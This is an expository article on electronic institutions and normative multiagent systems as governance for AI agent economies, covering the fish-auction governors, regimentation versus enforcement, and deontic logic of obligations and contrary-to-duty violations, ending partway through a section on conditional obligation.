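# Electronic Institutions and Normative Multiagent Systems as Governance for Agent Economies

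## What electronic institutions and normative multiagent systems are

An electronic institution is software that defines roles, permitted interactions and rules for autonomous programs, and applies those rules while the programs run. It is a type of normative multiagent system, which is a system of several such programs with mechanisms to represent, communicate, monitor, enforce and change the rules that govern them. Computer scientists have built both since the 1990s, often intending them for markets. In this literature, an *agent* is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, either for itself or for a person or organisation it represents, called its *principal*.

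*Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) describes, for example, MASFIT, a system that lets buyers who are not at the port send software agents to bid in several Catalan fish auctions at once. These are Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody takes the lot. A toolbox supplies a basic agent that can follow the auction's conventions, but buyers can supply the part that decides when to bid and how high. The market therefore cannot rely on reading an agent's code to predict what it will do. Instead, it requires buyers to sign a contract and put up guarantees, and it passes all of each agent's messages through a *governor*, a component that belongs to the market. The only change people bidding in the hall notice is that they can now lose a lot to a buyer who is not in the room. MASFIT was still in user tests when Noriega wrote, with commercial deployment pending.

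### Open systems and norms

A market like this is an *open system*, which Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues describe in *Modeling Agent Institutions* by four features: nobody knows beforehand which agents will take part or when they will come and go; the institution does not know the agents' goals; it does not control how they make decisions; and they may not comply with its conventions. A warehouse in which one firm programs every robot has none of these features. Its owner can correct bad behaviour by rewriting the code, whereas the operator of an open market has to use rules.

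A *norm* is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Norms that oblige, permit or prohibit conduct are *regulative*. For example, a buyer who wins a lot must pay for it before collecting it. *Constitutive* norms define what counts as what. For example, a certain message, sent while the price is falling, counts as a bid at the price then on the board. Regulative norms like the payment rule depend on constitutive ones, since nobody owes money for a lot until something counts as having won it. Noriega illustrates this with a criminal trial, in which people exchange statements and a constitutive rule makes the last statement a sentence that somebody carries out. Agents in an electronic market depend on constitutive rules in the same way, because they can only send messages.

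Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) argue in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* that norms are soft constraints, which means that some agents will break them and the designer has to provide for what happens then. They argue that programmers' long-standing practice of excluding unwanted behaviour in the specification misses this distinctive feature of norms. They also note that permissions are hard to express as constraints. The rule "no bids after the bell" limits behaviour, but "registered buyers may inspect the catch" does not, even though it matters a good deal to a buyer who is turned away.

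### Regimentation and enforcement

There are two ways to put a norm into effect. *Regimentation* makes the forbidden action impossible. *Enforcement* leaves the action possible, but detects violations and responds with a *sanction*, such as a fine, a suspension or a loss of reputation. AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) illustrate the difference with public transport. A passenger without a ticket can't get through a metro gate but can board a train, where an inspector checks tickets.

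Online shops regiment payment. As Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, observe, a customer cannot get the goods sent out before agreeing to a charge on a credit card. Late delivery is another matter. No software can make a lorry arrive on time, so a market that cares about punctuality has to record arrivals and penalise the sellers who miss them. That takes further norms. Grossi and colleagues separate the *substantive* norm (deliver by Friday) from the *check* norm that obliges somebody to look, and from the *reaction* norm that fixes what follows. They put the relation in a formula. Let $S$ be the norms a designer wants in force, $\text{Regiment}(S)$ those that the software makes unbreakable, and $\text{Enforce}(X)$ the set $X$ together with its check and reaction norms. Then

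$$\text{Implement}(S) = \text{Enforce}(S \setminus \text{Regiment}(S)).$$

If the designer regiments every norm, making violations impossible, nothing remains to enforce. Otherwise, enforcement adds norms that also need implementing, because an inspector can fail to inspect. The regress stops at a level that is fully regimented, such as a fine that the system deducts automatically, or at a level where nobody punishes failure. Grossi and colleagues think one level of enforcement is enough for electronic institutions, because the designer also programs the enforcing agents and can rely on them. They concede in a footnote that this would no longer hold if an institution hired outside agents as enforcers.

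Regimenting every norm can make a system too burdensome to use. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the courier waits while the addressee opens the parcel and confirms its condition. This would prevent anyone from receiving damaged goods, but people wouldn't put up with it. Regimentation also keeps participants from learning whether others would follow the rules by choice. Computer chess doesn't allow illegal moves, so a player's compliance isn't evidence of honesty. On a real board, with a referee who may be looking elsewhere, a player who never cheats earns some of the opponent's trust.

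Researchers have not fully agreed on whether a rule that nobody can break is still a norm. For Grossi and colleagues, a regimented norm, which agents cannot violate, is "just a fact" to the agent. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) describe regulation as "control despite autonomy", with a life cycle in which people promulgate rules, obey or disobey them, enforce them, update them and revoke them. An unbreakable rule would skip the stages of obeying or disobeying and enforcement. Fornara and colleagues accept that talk of norms has a point only where violation is possible, but add that practice is more varied and that electronic markets, for example, may need full regimentation. For a market operator, whether unbreakable rules count as norms matters less than which rules the software can make unbreakable and which concern events, such as a delivery or the quality of a crate of hake, that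 can only be reported to it afterwards.

### What agent institutions borrow from human ones

The word "institution" comes from economics, law and philosophy, and Fornara and colleagues pick out three features that the software versions take over.

The oldest is the distinction between brute and institutional facts. It is a brute fact that a crate of fish is on the floor of the hall, and an *institutional fact* that the crate belongs to the buyer in the third row. Ownership holds because of a rule, and it can change without anybody touching the crate. An electronic institution records institutional facts and needs a dependable link to the brute ones.

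Institutions are also separate from the agents who take part in them. An auction's rules remain in place as buyers come and go, and they apply to people according to their role in the auction, regardless of who they are. In software, programmers specify the institution without reference to how any participant works internally.

The third borrowed idea is governance. Conventions have no effect unless they are upheld, so every institution has some mechanism for upholding them. Theories of human institutions differ mostly over what that mechanism is, and the software systems differ in much the same way.

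One of those differences, over whether institutions are conventions or organisations, bears directly on markets. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom treated institutions as conventions, and organisations as the bodies that put them into practice. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and artificial intelligence, treated institutions as organisations with rules and procedures. Fornara and colleagues broadly agree with North and Ostrom. They say bluntly that an institution concerns what can be done, while an organisation concerns who does it. The institution creates a virtual environment, and the organisation has staff, money, customers and an address. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, ties the two more closely by treating an institution as a set of norms and an organisation as an instance of an institution.

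Compranet, the Mexican federal government's procurement system and another of Noriega's examples, involves both an institution and an organisation. The institution is a protocol that is essentially the same for every purchase. An agency publishes a call, suppliers pay for the detailed request and may ask for clarifications that all of them can read, bids stay secret until the award, and the system enforces the deadlines and keeps copies of every document for appeals. The organisation is the Comptroller's Office, which runs the computers and audits the contracts. People use "Compranet" to mean both, and Fornara and colleagues admit that researchers also blur the distinction. This is harmless until a supplier unfairly loses a contract and wants to sue, because it must then identify the organisation responsible for the protocol.

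### Robots, fish and norms: a short history

Robotics provided an early, precise version of the idea that programs written by different people could share a code of conduct. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. One programmer could not plan for them all, especially as robots would come and go. If the robots were left unconstrained, resolving conflicts as they arose could overwhelm a central controller or require the robots to negotiate at every step. The paper instead proposes *social laws* that everyone adopts in advance. For example, if each robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

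They also showed how such laws restrict agents' freedom. On an $n \times n$ grid, a law can prevent all collisions between robots that cannot sense one another by sending every robot along one fixed snaking route through all the cells, but a robot may then need on the order of $n^2$ steps to reach a neighbouring cell. If the robots can see neighbouring cells, a subtler law can lay a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, with first-come-first-served junctions, and let the robots plan routes close to the best available. Finding a useful law automatically, given what the agents can do and which goals they may have, is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

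All these guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the laws. Robots have little to gain from driving on the left, but traders can gain a good deal from not paying. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that following some of the laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer, and that the theory had not covered whether its laws would be stable among such agents.

Work on auctions began with the problem of supervising participants. Noriega's thesis, *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997), took the fish market of Blanes, on the Catalan coast, as its model. Buyers and sellers there had long traded at great speed despite their opposed interests. Noriega attributed this to the auction house, which defines and enforces stable conditions on the availability, presentation and delivery of goods, on who may buy and sell, on how people behave on the premises, and on whether they honour the commitments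 they make in public. The thesis proposed software, including governors, that would perform the same functions for any agent, human or artificial, whatever its internal composition.

Noriega wanted the rules to hold both the agents and the auction house accountable, as well as to keep order in the hall. If the rules are explicit enough, an independent auditor can certify that an agent conforms to them, and can establish that the auction house failed to apply them in a particular sale. The agent's owner could then, in principle, sue the auction house and win. Later discussions of how to police agents tend to leave out the auction house's accountability. That accountability depends on a court outside the software, and the thesis lists doubt about the enforcement of contracts as one of the things holding electronic commerce back.

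A wider research programme brought this work together in the following decade. In 2005, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised the first symposium on normative multiagent systems, attended by logicians who study obligation, sociologists and builders of agents. They defined these systems as ones in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and which specify how far agents may modify those norms. Two years later, participants at a second workshop agreed on a longer definition centred on mechanisms for communicating, creating, changing and enforcing norms and for detecting violations. In *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008) interpreted the change as a move from a legalistic view, in which norms come from above and sanctions motivate compliance, towards an interactionist one, in which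 norms arise from interactions between agents and blame or exclusion is often enough to secure compliance.

Researchers arranged the field's goals in levels. At the lowest level, a designer imposes norms and the system enforces them automatically, as with social laws. At the second, the system represents norms explicitly, so agents can communicate and negotiate about them. At the third, which existing systems had reached by 2008, agents can add and remove norms under the system's own procedures. At higher levels, norms create a social reality and, eventually, a moral one. When the workshop voted on scenarios for the next generation of systems, more than half the votes went to virtual communities such as the online world Second Life. Electronic commerce under centralised institutions got less than a fifth. The researchers best equipped to write rules for markets of agents were therefore losing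 interest in them about fifteen years before such markets became a pressing matter.

### Agent economies

An *agent economy* is a set of markets in which AI agents buy, sell, negotiate or contract with one another or with people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and expect a very large one to arise by accident unless somebody designs it. In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday room for the same date and bargain over it with a third agent. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it later spends on a request its user cares about more. Even this small exchange needs several norms to settle what counts as giving way, when the payment is owed, and what happens if the third agent promises the room to both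 assistants.

The subject has returned because agents can now do such things without a purpose-built program for each market. Tomašev and colleagues point to the agents' autonomy, the range of roles they can fill, and new standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, that let systems from different makers work together. They also argue for settling the rules beforehand, because software that makes thousands of decisions in an instant leaves no time for a person to step in. Automated trading by much simpler programs is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse. The new agents also have weaknesses that a bidding program of 1997 did not, such as inventing facts and being open to manipulation by whoever they are talking to.

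The older work fits these agents well in one respect, because it never assumed that anyone could inspect a participant's internal workings. It is doubtful how well it fits the way they communicate. The Fishmarket agents used a small formal language in which a bid could not be mistaken for anything else, whereas a language model can haggle in ordinary prose, which often leaves it unclear whether a party has made a commitment.

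Whether electronic institutions can govern such markets therefore depends on two conditions. Their formalisms must capture obligations and violations as traders and courts understand them, including what an agent owes after it breaks a rule. The institutions must also be able to bind agents in real markets, where the principal may be hard to find, the money moves through another party's system, and an excluded agent may return the next day under another name.

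## How an electronic institution controls what agents can do

Marc Esteva, Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra, Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed the electronic institution described in this section. As Fornara and colleagues describe it, an agent can only send messages, enter or leave the institution, and move from one activity to another. Actions such as paying for goods or handing them over must be represented by messages, so the software only has to check messages. A message changes the institution's records if it complies with the rules and has no effect otherwise.

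### Roles, scenes and duties

Designers first fix a shared language and a set of roles, which together make up the *dialogical framework*. Noriega, in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, writes every message in one form,

$$\lambda(\text{speaker}, \text{hearer}; \varphi; t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the kind of message (a request, say, or a declaration), $\varphi$ is its content and $t$ is the time. Some roles are internal, which means that staff agents under the institution's control play them. Others are external and open to agents that belong to somebody else. Designers can also declare two roles incompatible, so that no agent is both auctioneer and buyer in the same market.

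A *scene* is a conversation with a fixed protocol, represented as a state machine. Each node is a state of the conversation, and each arc is labeled with the message or time-out that moves the conversation to another state. After an auctioneer calls a price, for example, the only arcs are for a bid and a time-out, so agents can't send any other message at that point, such as a complaint about the price. The scene's definition also sets how many agents may play each role and at which states agents in each role may enter or leave.

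The *performative structure* joins the scenes into a network. *Transitions* between scenes can hold agents until others arrive, let them change roles, or send them into several scenes at once. In the specification of the Blanes fish auction, buyers pass from an admission scene to an auction room, then to settlement or the exit. A buyer's agent can be active in more than one room, but the institution keeps a single credit balance for it and reduces that balance whenever the agent commits to pay in any room.

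Some duties begin in one scene and fall due in another. Noriega expresses them through *rules of behaviour*, which in their simplest case have the form

$$\text{uttered}(s, w, i) \wedge e \;\rightarrow\; \text{uttered}(s', w', i') \wedge e'.$$

An electronic institution can have a rule that if some agent sends message $i$ at state $w$ of scene $s$, and condition $e$ holds, then some agent must send message $i'$ at state $w'$ of scene $s'$, subject to condition $e'$. For example, if $i$ is the auctioneer's declaration that a buyer has won a box for 2,600 pesetas, then $i'$ is the buyer's payment message in the settlement scene, and $e'$ requires the amount to be 2,600. Noriega treats the "then" part of the rule as an obligation, although the notation doesn't distinguish "must pay" from "will pay", as logics of obligation try to do.

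A rule that buyers must pay cannot make a buyer's agent send the payment. The designer can, however, regiment the exit so that a buyer can leave the auction house only after paying what it owes. This works when the agent leaves through the normal procedure, but it does little when the owner simply switches the agent off. To cover that case, the auction house needs to hold a deposit from the buyer.

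### ISLANDER and AMELI

Designers draw an institution in ISLANDER, a graphical editor, which checks the drawing and saves it as a file that other software can run. Fornara and colleagues list four checks. Every role and term in the messages must have a definition. Every role in a scene must have a way in and a way out. Every state of a scene must be reachable from its starting state. Finally, an agent that takes on a duty must be able to reach the scene where the duty falls due. This last check would catch a market in which a buyer could win a box but have no route to the settlement desk, though it doesn't guarantee that a buyer who can pay will do so.

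Two companion tools help with testing an institution and building its agents. SIMDEI simulates the institution before it opens, and aBUILDER generates skeleton agents that can navigate the scenes but need a trader to add their decision-making.

AMELI is the middleware that runs the finished institution. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) stress in *AMELI* that it can interpret any institution specification, so a new market needs its own specification but no new enforcement program. AMELI has a private layer, which outside agents cannot reach, and a public one. In the private layer, an institution manager handles entry and exit, and each scene and each transition has its own manager. The public layer consists of governors, one for each participating agent. Owners can build their agents in any way, provided each agent has a channel to its governor.

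Suppose the auctioneer calls a price of 2,600 pesetas for a box, and a buyer's agent bids. The agent sends the bid to its governor because, inside the institution, it cannot communicate directly with the auctioneer or other buyers. The governor holds a copy of the specification and of the institution's current state. It uses these to check whether the agent is playing a buyer in that scene, whether a price is standing, and whether the waiting time has run out. If the bid fails a check, the governor does not pass it on. Under the convention in Noriega's thesis, the institution ignores a disallowed message and the scene's state does not change. If the bid passes, the governor forwards it to the scene manager, which moves the scene to its next state. The governors are then notified of the change, and each passes on to its own agent only the information that agent is entitled to receive.

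In Noriega's account of MASFIT, the system for remote bidding in Catalan fish auctions, the market either admits or refuses a message, and holds the buyer strictly to whatever it admits. The governor does not assess whether a bid is wise.

### A box of prawns, call by call

The designers of the Fishmarket, the software version of the Blanes auction, made some rules impossible to break and enforced others with fines. *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments* (Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2000) gives the bidding rules as an algorithm, along with the settings for a tournament between student-built agents. Each buyer started an auction with 5,000 pesetas of credit, and the price fell by 10 pesetas a second. A buyer who could not cover a bid paid a fine of 25% of the price, and the auctioneer then reopened the round 25% above the last call. The following example uses the tournament's rules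 and settings, with some details of admission and settlement from Noriega's thesis, but the buyers and the box are invented.

A seller registers a box of prawns. The auction house sets a starting price of 4,000 pesetas, and the seller sets a reserve of 1,600, below which the box is not for sale. Buyers A, B and C register and open their credit lines. The admission scene excludes anyone the house has expelled, and once bidding starts nobody can enter or leave the hall. The real hall at Blanes doesn't have this last rule, which Noriega added to keep conditions fair in a virtual hall. A and B still have 5,000 pesetas each, while C has spent 4,000 on earlier boxes and has 1,000 left.

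When a single buyer with credit $c$ bids at price $p$, the house looks up the buyer's account and does one of three things:

$$
\begin{cases}
c \ge p: & \text{sell the box and reduce } c \text{ by } p\\
0.25p \le c < p: & \text{reduce } c \text{ by } 0.25p \text{ and reopen at } 1.25p\\
c < 0.25p: & \text{expel the buyer and reopen at } 1.25p
\end{cases}
$$

The price starts to fall, and after two minutes it reaches 2,800.

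| Price called | Bidder | What the house does | Next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | A and B | Declares a tie, without checking credit | 3,500 |
| 2,800 | C, with 1,000 | Fines C 700, which leaves 300 | 3,500 |
| 2,400 | C, with 300 | Expels C, who cannot pay a fine of 600, and keeps the 300 | 3,000 |
| 2,600 | A, with 5,000 | Sells the box to A, which leaves 2,400 | Next box |

A buyer cannot bid when no price is standing, offer a price other than the one called, or leave during the round. Buyer A cannot win the box and then refuse to pay, because the house takes the 2,600 pesetas from A's credit as soon as it confirms that the bid is valid. It credits the seller with the same sum less a commission. Before leaving the market, A's agent must pass through a settlement scene, where it gets a statement and the house releases the rest of its credit. The seller's agent cannot leave until the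 house has paid for or returned every box that agent registered.

C's unfunded bids, on the other hand, are possible and only carry a penalty. The house keeps every buyer's account, so the software could have stopped those bids before they interrupted the sale. According to *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, the traditional auction house does something similar by making sure that buyers have enough credit before it lets them bid. The Fishmarket's designers chose a fine instead, so everyone else had to go through two restarts. Designers therefore have some choice about what a market regiments, even for acts that its software fully controls.

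The house neither blocks nor punishes ties. Noriega kept the Blanes custom of not checking tied buyers' credit, because a tie shows the others what a box is worth to somebody. A buyer with no money can therefore push the price up without being fined, as long as another buyer bids at the same call. If nobody else does, the buyer with no money is fined, and Noriega thought this risk was enough to make abuse unlikely.

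Ties are a worse problem among programs than among people, since two agents with the same strategy may tie forever. The algorithm allows three restarts in a row. If the buyers tie again, it picks one of them at random and checks that buyer's credit. The three restarts multiply the price by $1.25^3 \approx 1.95$, so a tie at 2,800 pesetas would become one at about 5,469. That is more than any buyer's credit, so the chosen buyer would be fined about 1,367 pesetas and there would be no sale.

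The rule, as Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar print it, can also loop forever, because a call that attracts no bids resets the count of ties to zero. Suppose two agents both bid at exactly 2,800 and never higher. They tie, the price jumps to 3,500 and falls for 70 seconds without a bid, and they tie again with the count at zero, so they never reach the random draw. None of ISLANDER's four checks covers this kind of loop, in which every state is reachable and every message is legal. Regimentation guarantees that agents follow the protocol even where it is flawed.

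### Organisation models and artificial institutions

Other researchers started from an organisation's structure instead of its conversations. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) surveys several such models. The work MOISE+ builds on separates an organisation's structure (its roles, groups and links) from the agents that fill it at a given moment. MOISE+ adds a layer for functions and another for duties. OperA has an organisational model, an interaction model, and between them a social model in which each agent takes on a role through a "social contract". Fornara and colleagues describe OMNI, a descendant of OperA, as organising activity in scripts built around a collective goal. This design suits the staff of an auction house better than its customers, who compete for the same goods.

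Tomic and colleagues say that agents cannot violate norms in ISLANDER or in S-MOISE+, the software that implements MOISE+. This is true of ISLANDER's standard design, but the Barcelona group later added an optional set of norms outside the performative structure, with an inference engine that checks each message before it reaches the scene. Designers can make some of these norms unbreakable and specify corrective actions for when agents violate others.

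OCeAN, a framework that Fornara and colleagues developed for what they call artificial institutions, distinguishes between the *power* to perform an act and *permission* to perform it, which the Fishmarket's protocol does not. An act is void if the agent lacks the power to perform it, but if the agent has the power and lacks only permission, the act takes effect and counts as a violation. For example, a marketplace might forbid holders of a certain office to bid in its auctions. If one of them bids anyway, a governor would have to pass the bid or drop it, whereas an institution using OCeAN can treat the bid as valid, let the sale stand and record an offence. Courts and traders often need this option, because an innocent seller should not lose a sale over a rule that bound only the buyer.

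OCeAN also gives messages a social meaning, so that making a promise creates a commitment. In the Barcelona design, "promise" is only a label on a message, and the designer has to write its consequences into the scenes.

This expressiveness made OCeAN hard to run efficiently. The team began with a notation adapted from software design, but had difficulty matching norms to agents' actions efficiently. It then rewrote the framework in the Event Calculus, a logic for reasoning about how actions change things over time, and simulated an English (ascending-price) auction. Fornara and colleagues report that performance "did not scale well" as the number of concepts and agents grew. The team moved to OWL, a standard web language for defining concepts, which has efficient reasoning software. OWL does not treat a missing fact as false, so the team had to add a rule that an agent has not acted if the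 system cannot infer by the deadline that it did. OCeAN also lacked an equivalent of ISLANDER's checks on a design before it runs.

### Which institutions ran for real

Compranet, the Mexican government's procurement system, handled the most serious business. Noriega reports that the law required federal ministries, agencies and public companies, including the national oil and electricity firms, to use it for all their purchases. It opened gradually from 1996 and became fully functional around 2002. Officials rewrote the procurement regulations until they were in effect a prose description of the system. Software agents took no part in running it, but suppliers used them to search for contracts, and the authorities used them to audit contracts and collect evidence of misconduct. Compranet shows that a government can do its purchasing through a fixed electronic protocol, but it provides little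 evidence about whether a governor can constrain a trading program.

MASFIT is closer to an agent market, but its status is less clear. Noriega described it in 2006 as still in user tests, while *Regulating Virtual Interactions* calls it "a production system". Neither source gives figures for boxes sold, buyers using agents, or defaults.

The same group's ideas were also used to rebuild a hotel information system as a layer of agents under institutional rules. By 2006 it was running in ten hotels with a total of 2,040 rooms. Most of the agents in a system like this belong to the company that sets the rules, so it is a weak test for an open market.

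The Fishmarket became a teaching and research tool. *To Bid or not To Bid* (Béjar and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2001) reports a tournament in which sixteen agents built by undergraduates competed in three knockout phases. The money was imaginary, so fines could at most lower the students' marks in a game. OCeAN's auctions remained prototypes. Its successor MANET, which places institutions inside a simulated environment, ran an energy marketplace, but a complete version was still under development when Fornara and colleagues wrote.

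d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues gave a full formal specification of electronic institutions in *Communicating Open Systems*, but companies mostly did not adopt the wider family of multiagent tools. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) judged industrial adoption of multiagent programming to be at an early stage. They noted that JADE, one of the communication platforms on which AMELI can run, was last released in 2017.

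### The limits of regimentation

A governor can block a message that breaks the rules, but it cannot ensure that agents carry out their agreements in the world. Noriega concedes this in a footnote on settlement in his thesis, where he writes that the sales slip ought to amount to the delivery of the goods and the return of the cash, "if the system were properly grounded". MASFIT's designers used contracts to address this problem. The auction house promises to pay the seller for every box sold, and if the buyer defaults, it draws on the credit line that the buyer set up on joining. The technology company commits to a level of service, with penalties if the system fails, and may insure itself against them.

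A fish auction is also unusually easy to govern. The fish is on the premises before the sale, and buyers pay before they take it away, so the auction house controls both sides of the exchange. An agent that sells next month's cloud computing, or a translation due on Friday, still controls the goods after the deal, however the institution arranges its scenes.

Regimentation controls only what passes through the governor, so it cannot stop traders from communicating elsewhere. MASFIT assumes such communication, since it allows one buyer to run a team of agents that share a plan and exchange information across several ports. If agents of rival owners used the same freedom to agree not to bid against each other, their governors would detect only an absence of bids, which the rules allow. ANTE, a framework that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira developed for electronic contracts, is designed for interactions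 outside the institution's control. Its agents deal with whomever they like, often without the institution's knowledge, and trusted third parties report the relevant payments and deliveries. This lets ANTE monitor acts that no governor could have handled, but it cannot block them.

Unbreakable rules also prevent violations that everyone would approve of. In Noriega's thesis, sellers in the auction hall hear everything, but the only message they can send there is a request to leave, and they cannot leave during a round. If a seller's agent learns while the price is falling that the prawns have spoiled, the seller cannot stop the sale. Only the market boss, a program probably under human supervision, can make an emergency stop, and doing so shuts down the whole auction. Noriega later pointed out that medical protocols have to leave doctors room for atypical cases and unforeseen developments,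 and that officials in public procurement need some discretion. For these activities, *Regulating Virtual Interactions* calls for institutions that can tolerate some breaches and respond to them with sanctions or repairs.

Noriega argues that traders in electronic commerce want stable conventions, certainty that each transaction will follow the rules exactly, and a division of risk that everyone knows beforehand. A rule that the operator might not enforce provides none of these. A buyer's agent in MASFIT can choose only when to bid and how much, not how to buy, and Noriega considers this "quite enough for an auction market".

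The reply is convincing for a sale that starts and finishes inside the auction house. Honest traders lose nothing when the software prevents bidding out of turn or withholding money the house already holds, and nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a breach occurred. The reply is much weaker for trades that continue after the message, and Noriega limits it accordingly, saying that MASFIT's model suits applications that are "heavy in individual agent's decision-making but light in interaction". Compranet was also a market, with far more at stake, but its designers regimented only the basic procedure. The law left too much open to interpretation for software to settle the rest, so they published the records, relied on suppliers and buyers with opposed interests to watch one another, and gave a central authority the power to punish.

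## How obligations and violations are written in logic

An auction house that holds both the fish and the money can build most of its rules into the sale. But trades that continue after the deal need a record of who must do what by when, written so that a program can check it against events and respond to a breach. Logicians have written duties in symbols since the 1950s, long before anyone wanted to run them as software. They found it hardest to express what a person should do after violating a duty.

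A small sale contract will serve as the test case. A buyer orders a crate of goods for €1,000 on these terms:

- The seller must deliver within five days of the order.
- The buyer must pay within three days of delivery.
- Late payment adds a surcharge of 10%.

A buyer who pays late therefore owes €1,100. The contract has no term for late delivery, a gap that some of the formalisms expose.

### Standard deontic logic

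*Deontic logic* is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its most studied system, *standard deontic logic*, adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. If $A$ is a sentence, $OA$ means "it is obligatory that $A$". Permission and prohibition are then defined as

$$PA = \neg O\neg A, \qquad FA = O\neg A.$$

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents, the system has two axioms and one rule about obligation:

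$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Distribution:} && O(A \to B) \to (OA \to OB)\\
&\text{No conflict:} && OA \to \neg O\neg A\\
&\text{Necessitation:} && \text{if } A \text{ is a theorem, so is } OA
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the distribution axiom, if $A$ is obligatory and "if $A$, then $B$" is obligatory, then $B$ is obligatory too. The no-conflict axiom rules out contradictory obligations. The necessitation rule makes logical truths obligatory, which logicians mostly accept as a technical convenience. The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual one, and $OA$ ("$A$ is obligatory") is true if $A$ holds in all the acceptable worlds. The actual world need not be acceptable, so people can break obligations.

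Let $d$ be "the seller delivers within five days", $p$ "the buyer pays the price within three days of delivery" and $s$ "the buyer pays the surcharge". The contract becomes

$$Od, \qquad d \to Op, \qquad (d \wedge \neg p) \to Os.$$

This version hides the deadlines inside the letters, so no program can compare them with a clock. $Od$ also leaves out who has to deliver, so the buyer would satisfy it by fetching the crate. Logicians can add an operator for "the seller brings it about that", but the formula still has no place for the person who is owed delivery and could release the seller from the obligation.

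The axioms also cause problems. A seller who promises its last crate to two buyers has two duties and can perform only one. A court would hold the seller to both and award damages for the one it broke, but the no-conflict axiom doesn't allow both duties to exist. The axioms also imply that anyone with a duty to pay an invoice has a duty to pay it or burn it, since paying makes "pay or burn" true. The philosopher Alf Ross raised this problem in 1941, using the example of a duty to post a letter.

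### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a more damaging example. To restate it for the sale contract, let $c$ be "the seller sends a cancellation notice".

| In words | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|
| The seller ought to deliver. | $Od$ |
| It ought to be that if the seller delivers, it sends no cancellation notice. | $O(d \to \neg c)$ |
| If the seller does not deliver, it ought to send one. | $\neg d \to Oc$ |
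| The seller does not deliver. | $\neg d$ |

Situations like this are common in business, and the four sentences are plainly consistent. The formulas are not:

1. Distribution turns $O(d \to \neg c)$ into $Od \to O\neg c$.
2. Together with $Od$, this gives $O\neg c$: the seller ought not to send a notice.
3. From $\neg d \to Oc$ and $\neg d$ comes $Oc$: the seller ought to send one.
4. By the no-conflict axiom, $Oc$ implies $\neg O\neg c$, which contradicts step 2.

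Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a program reasoning this way could conclude that the buyer owes a million euros.

The duty to send a notice after failing to deliver is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which applies because someone has violated another obligation. So are the surcharge and most duties to compensate or pay a fine. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), which uses Chisholm's example to teach logic with theorem-proving software, notes that the same pattern occurs in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

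In the table, $O$ is outside one conditional and inside the other. Putting it in the same place in both removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant. If $O$ goes outside both, the notice clause becomes $O(\neg d \to c)$, which already follows from $Od$, as does $O(\neg d \to x)$ for any $x$. A duty to pay on time would likewise entail both "it ought to be that a late payer pays 10% more" and "it ought to be that a late payer pays ten times more", so the formula could not show which surcharge the parties had agreed on. If $O$ goes inside both, $d \to O\neg c$ follows from the mere fact that the seller didn't deliver.

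Dropping the no-conflict axiom doesn't help much either. The seller would still have to both send and not send the notice, and in systems of this family one such dilemma makes every act both obligatory and forbidden, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. The entry also describes a "pragmatic oddity", which affects the surcharge clause though it produces no contradiction there. If the buyer is late, the formulas yield $O(p \wedge s)$, meaning the buyer ought to pay on time and also pay the penalty for being late.

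Dating the duties works for the sale contract, so that the seller ought to deliver until day five and ought to send the notice from day six. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) points out that this fails when nothing changes over time, as with a rule against dogs combined with rules about warning signs. A market could easily have the same problem if it banned raw milk and also required any stall that has raw milk to label it, because a stall selling raw milk would be under both duties at the same moment. The paper's remedy is to write norms as constraints that other norms can pre-empt.

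### Conditional obligation

Another repair replaces the combination of "if" and $O$ with a single operator, $O(B \mid A)$, meaning "if $A$, it is obligatory that $B$". The contract becomes $O(d \mid k)$, $O(p \mid d)$ and $O(s \mid d \wedge \neg p)$, where $k$ means "the buyer has ordered".

The logician Bengt Hansson gave this operator a meaning in 1969 by ranking worlds from better to worse: $O(B \mid A)$ is true if $B$ holds in all the best worlds where $A$ holds. For Chisholm's example, the following ranking works:

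1. The seller delivers and sends no notice.
2. The seller does not deliver but sends a notice.
3. The seller does not deliver and sends no notice.

The seller ought to deliver, because the best world overall includes delivery. If the seller delivers, there ought to be no notice, because the best world with delivery has none. If the seller doesn't deliver, there ought to be a notice, because the best world without delivery has one. All three duties are true, and they stay consistent when the seller fails to deliver.

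The cost appears when an agent asks what it must do now. It needs a rule for getting from $O(B \mid A)$ to plain $OB$, and there are two candidates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Factual detachment:} && A,\; O(B \mid A) \;\vdash\; OB\\
&\text{Deontic detachment:} && OA,\; O(B \mid A) \;\vdash\; OB
\end{aligned}
$$

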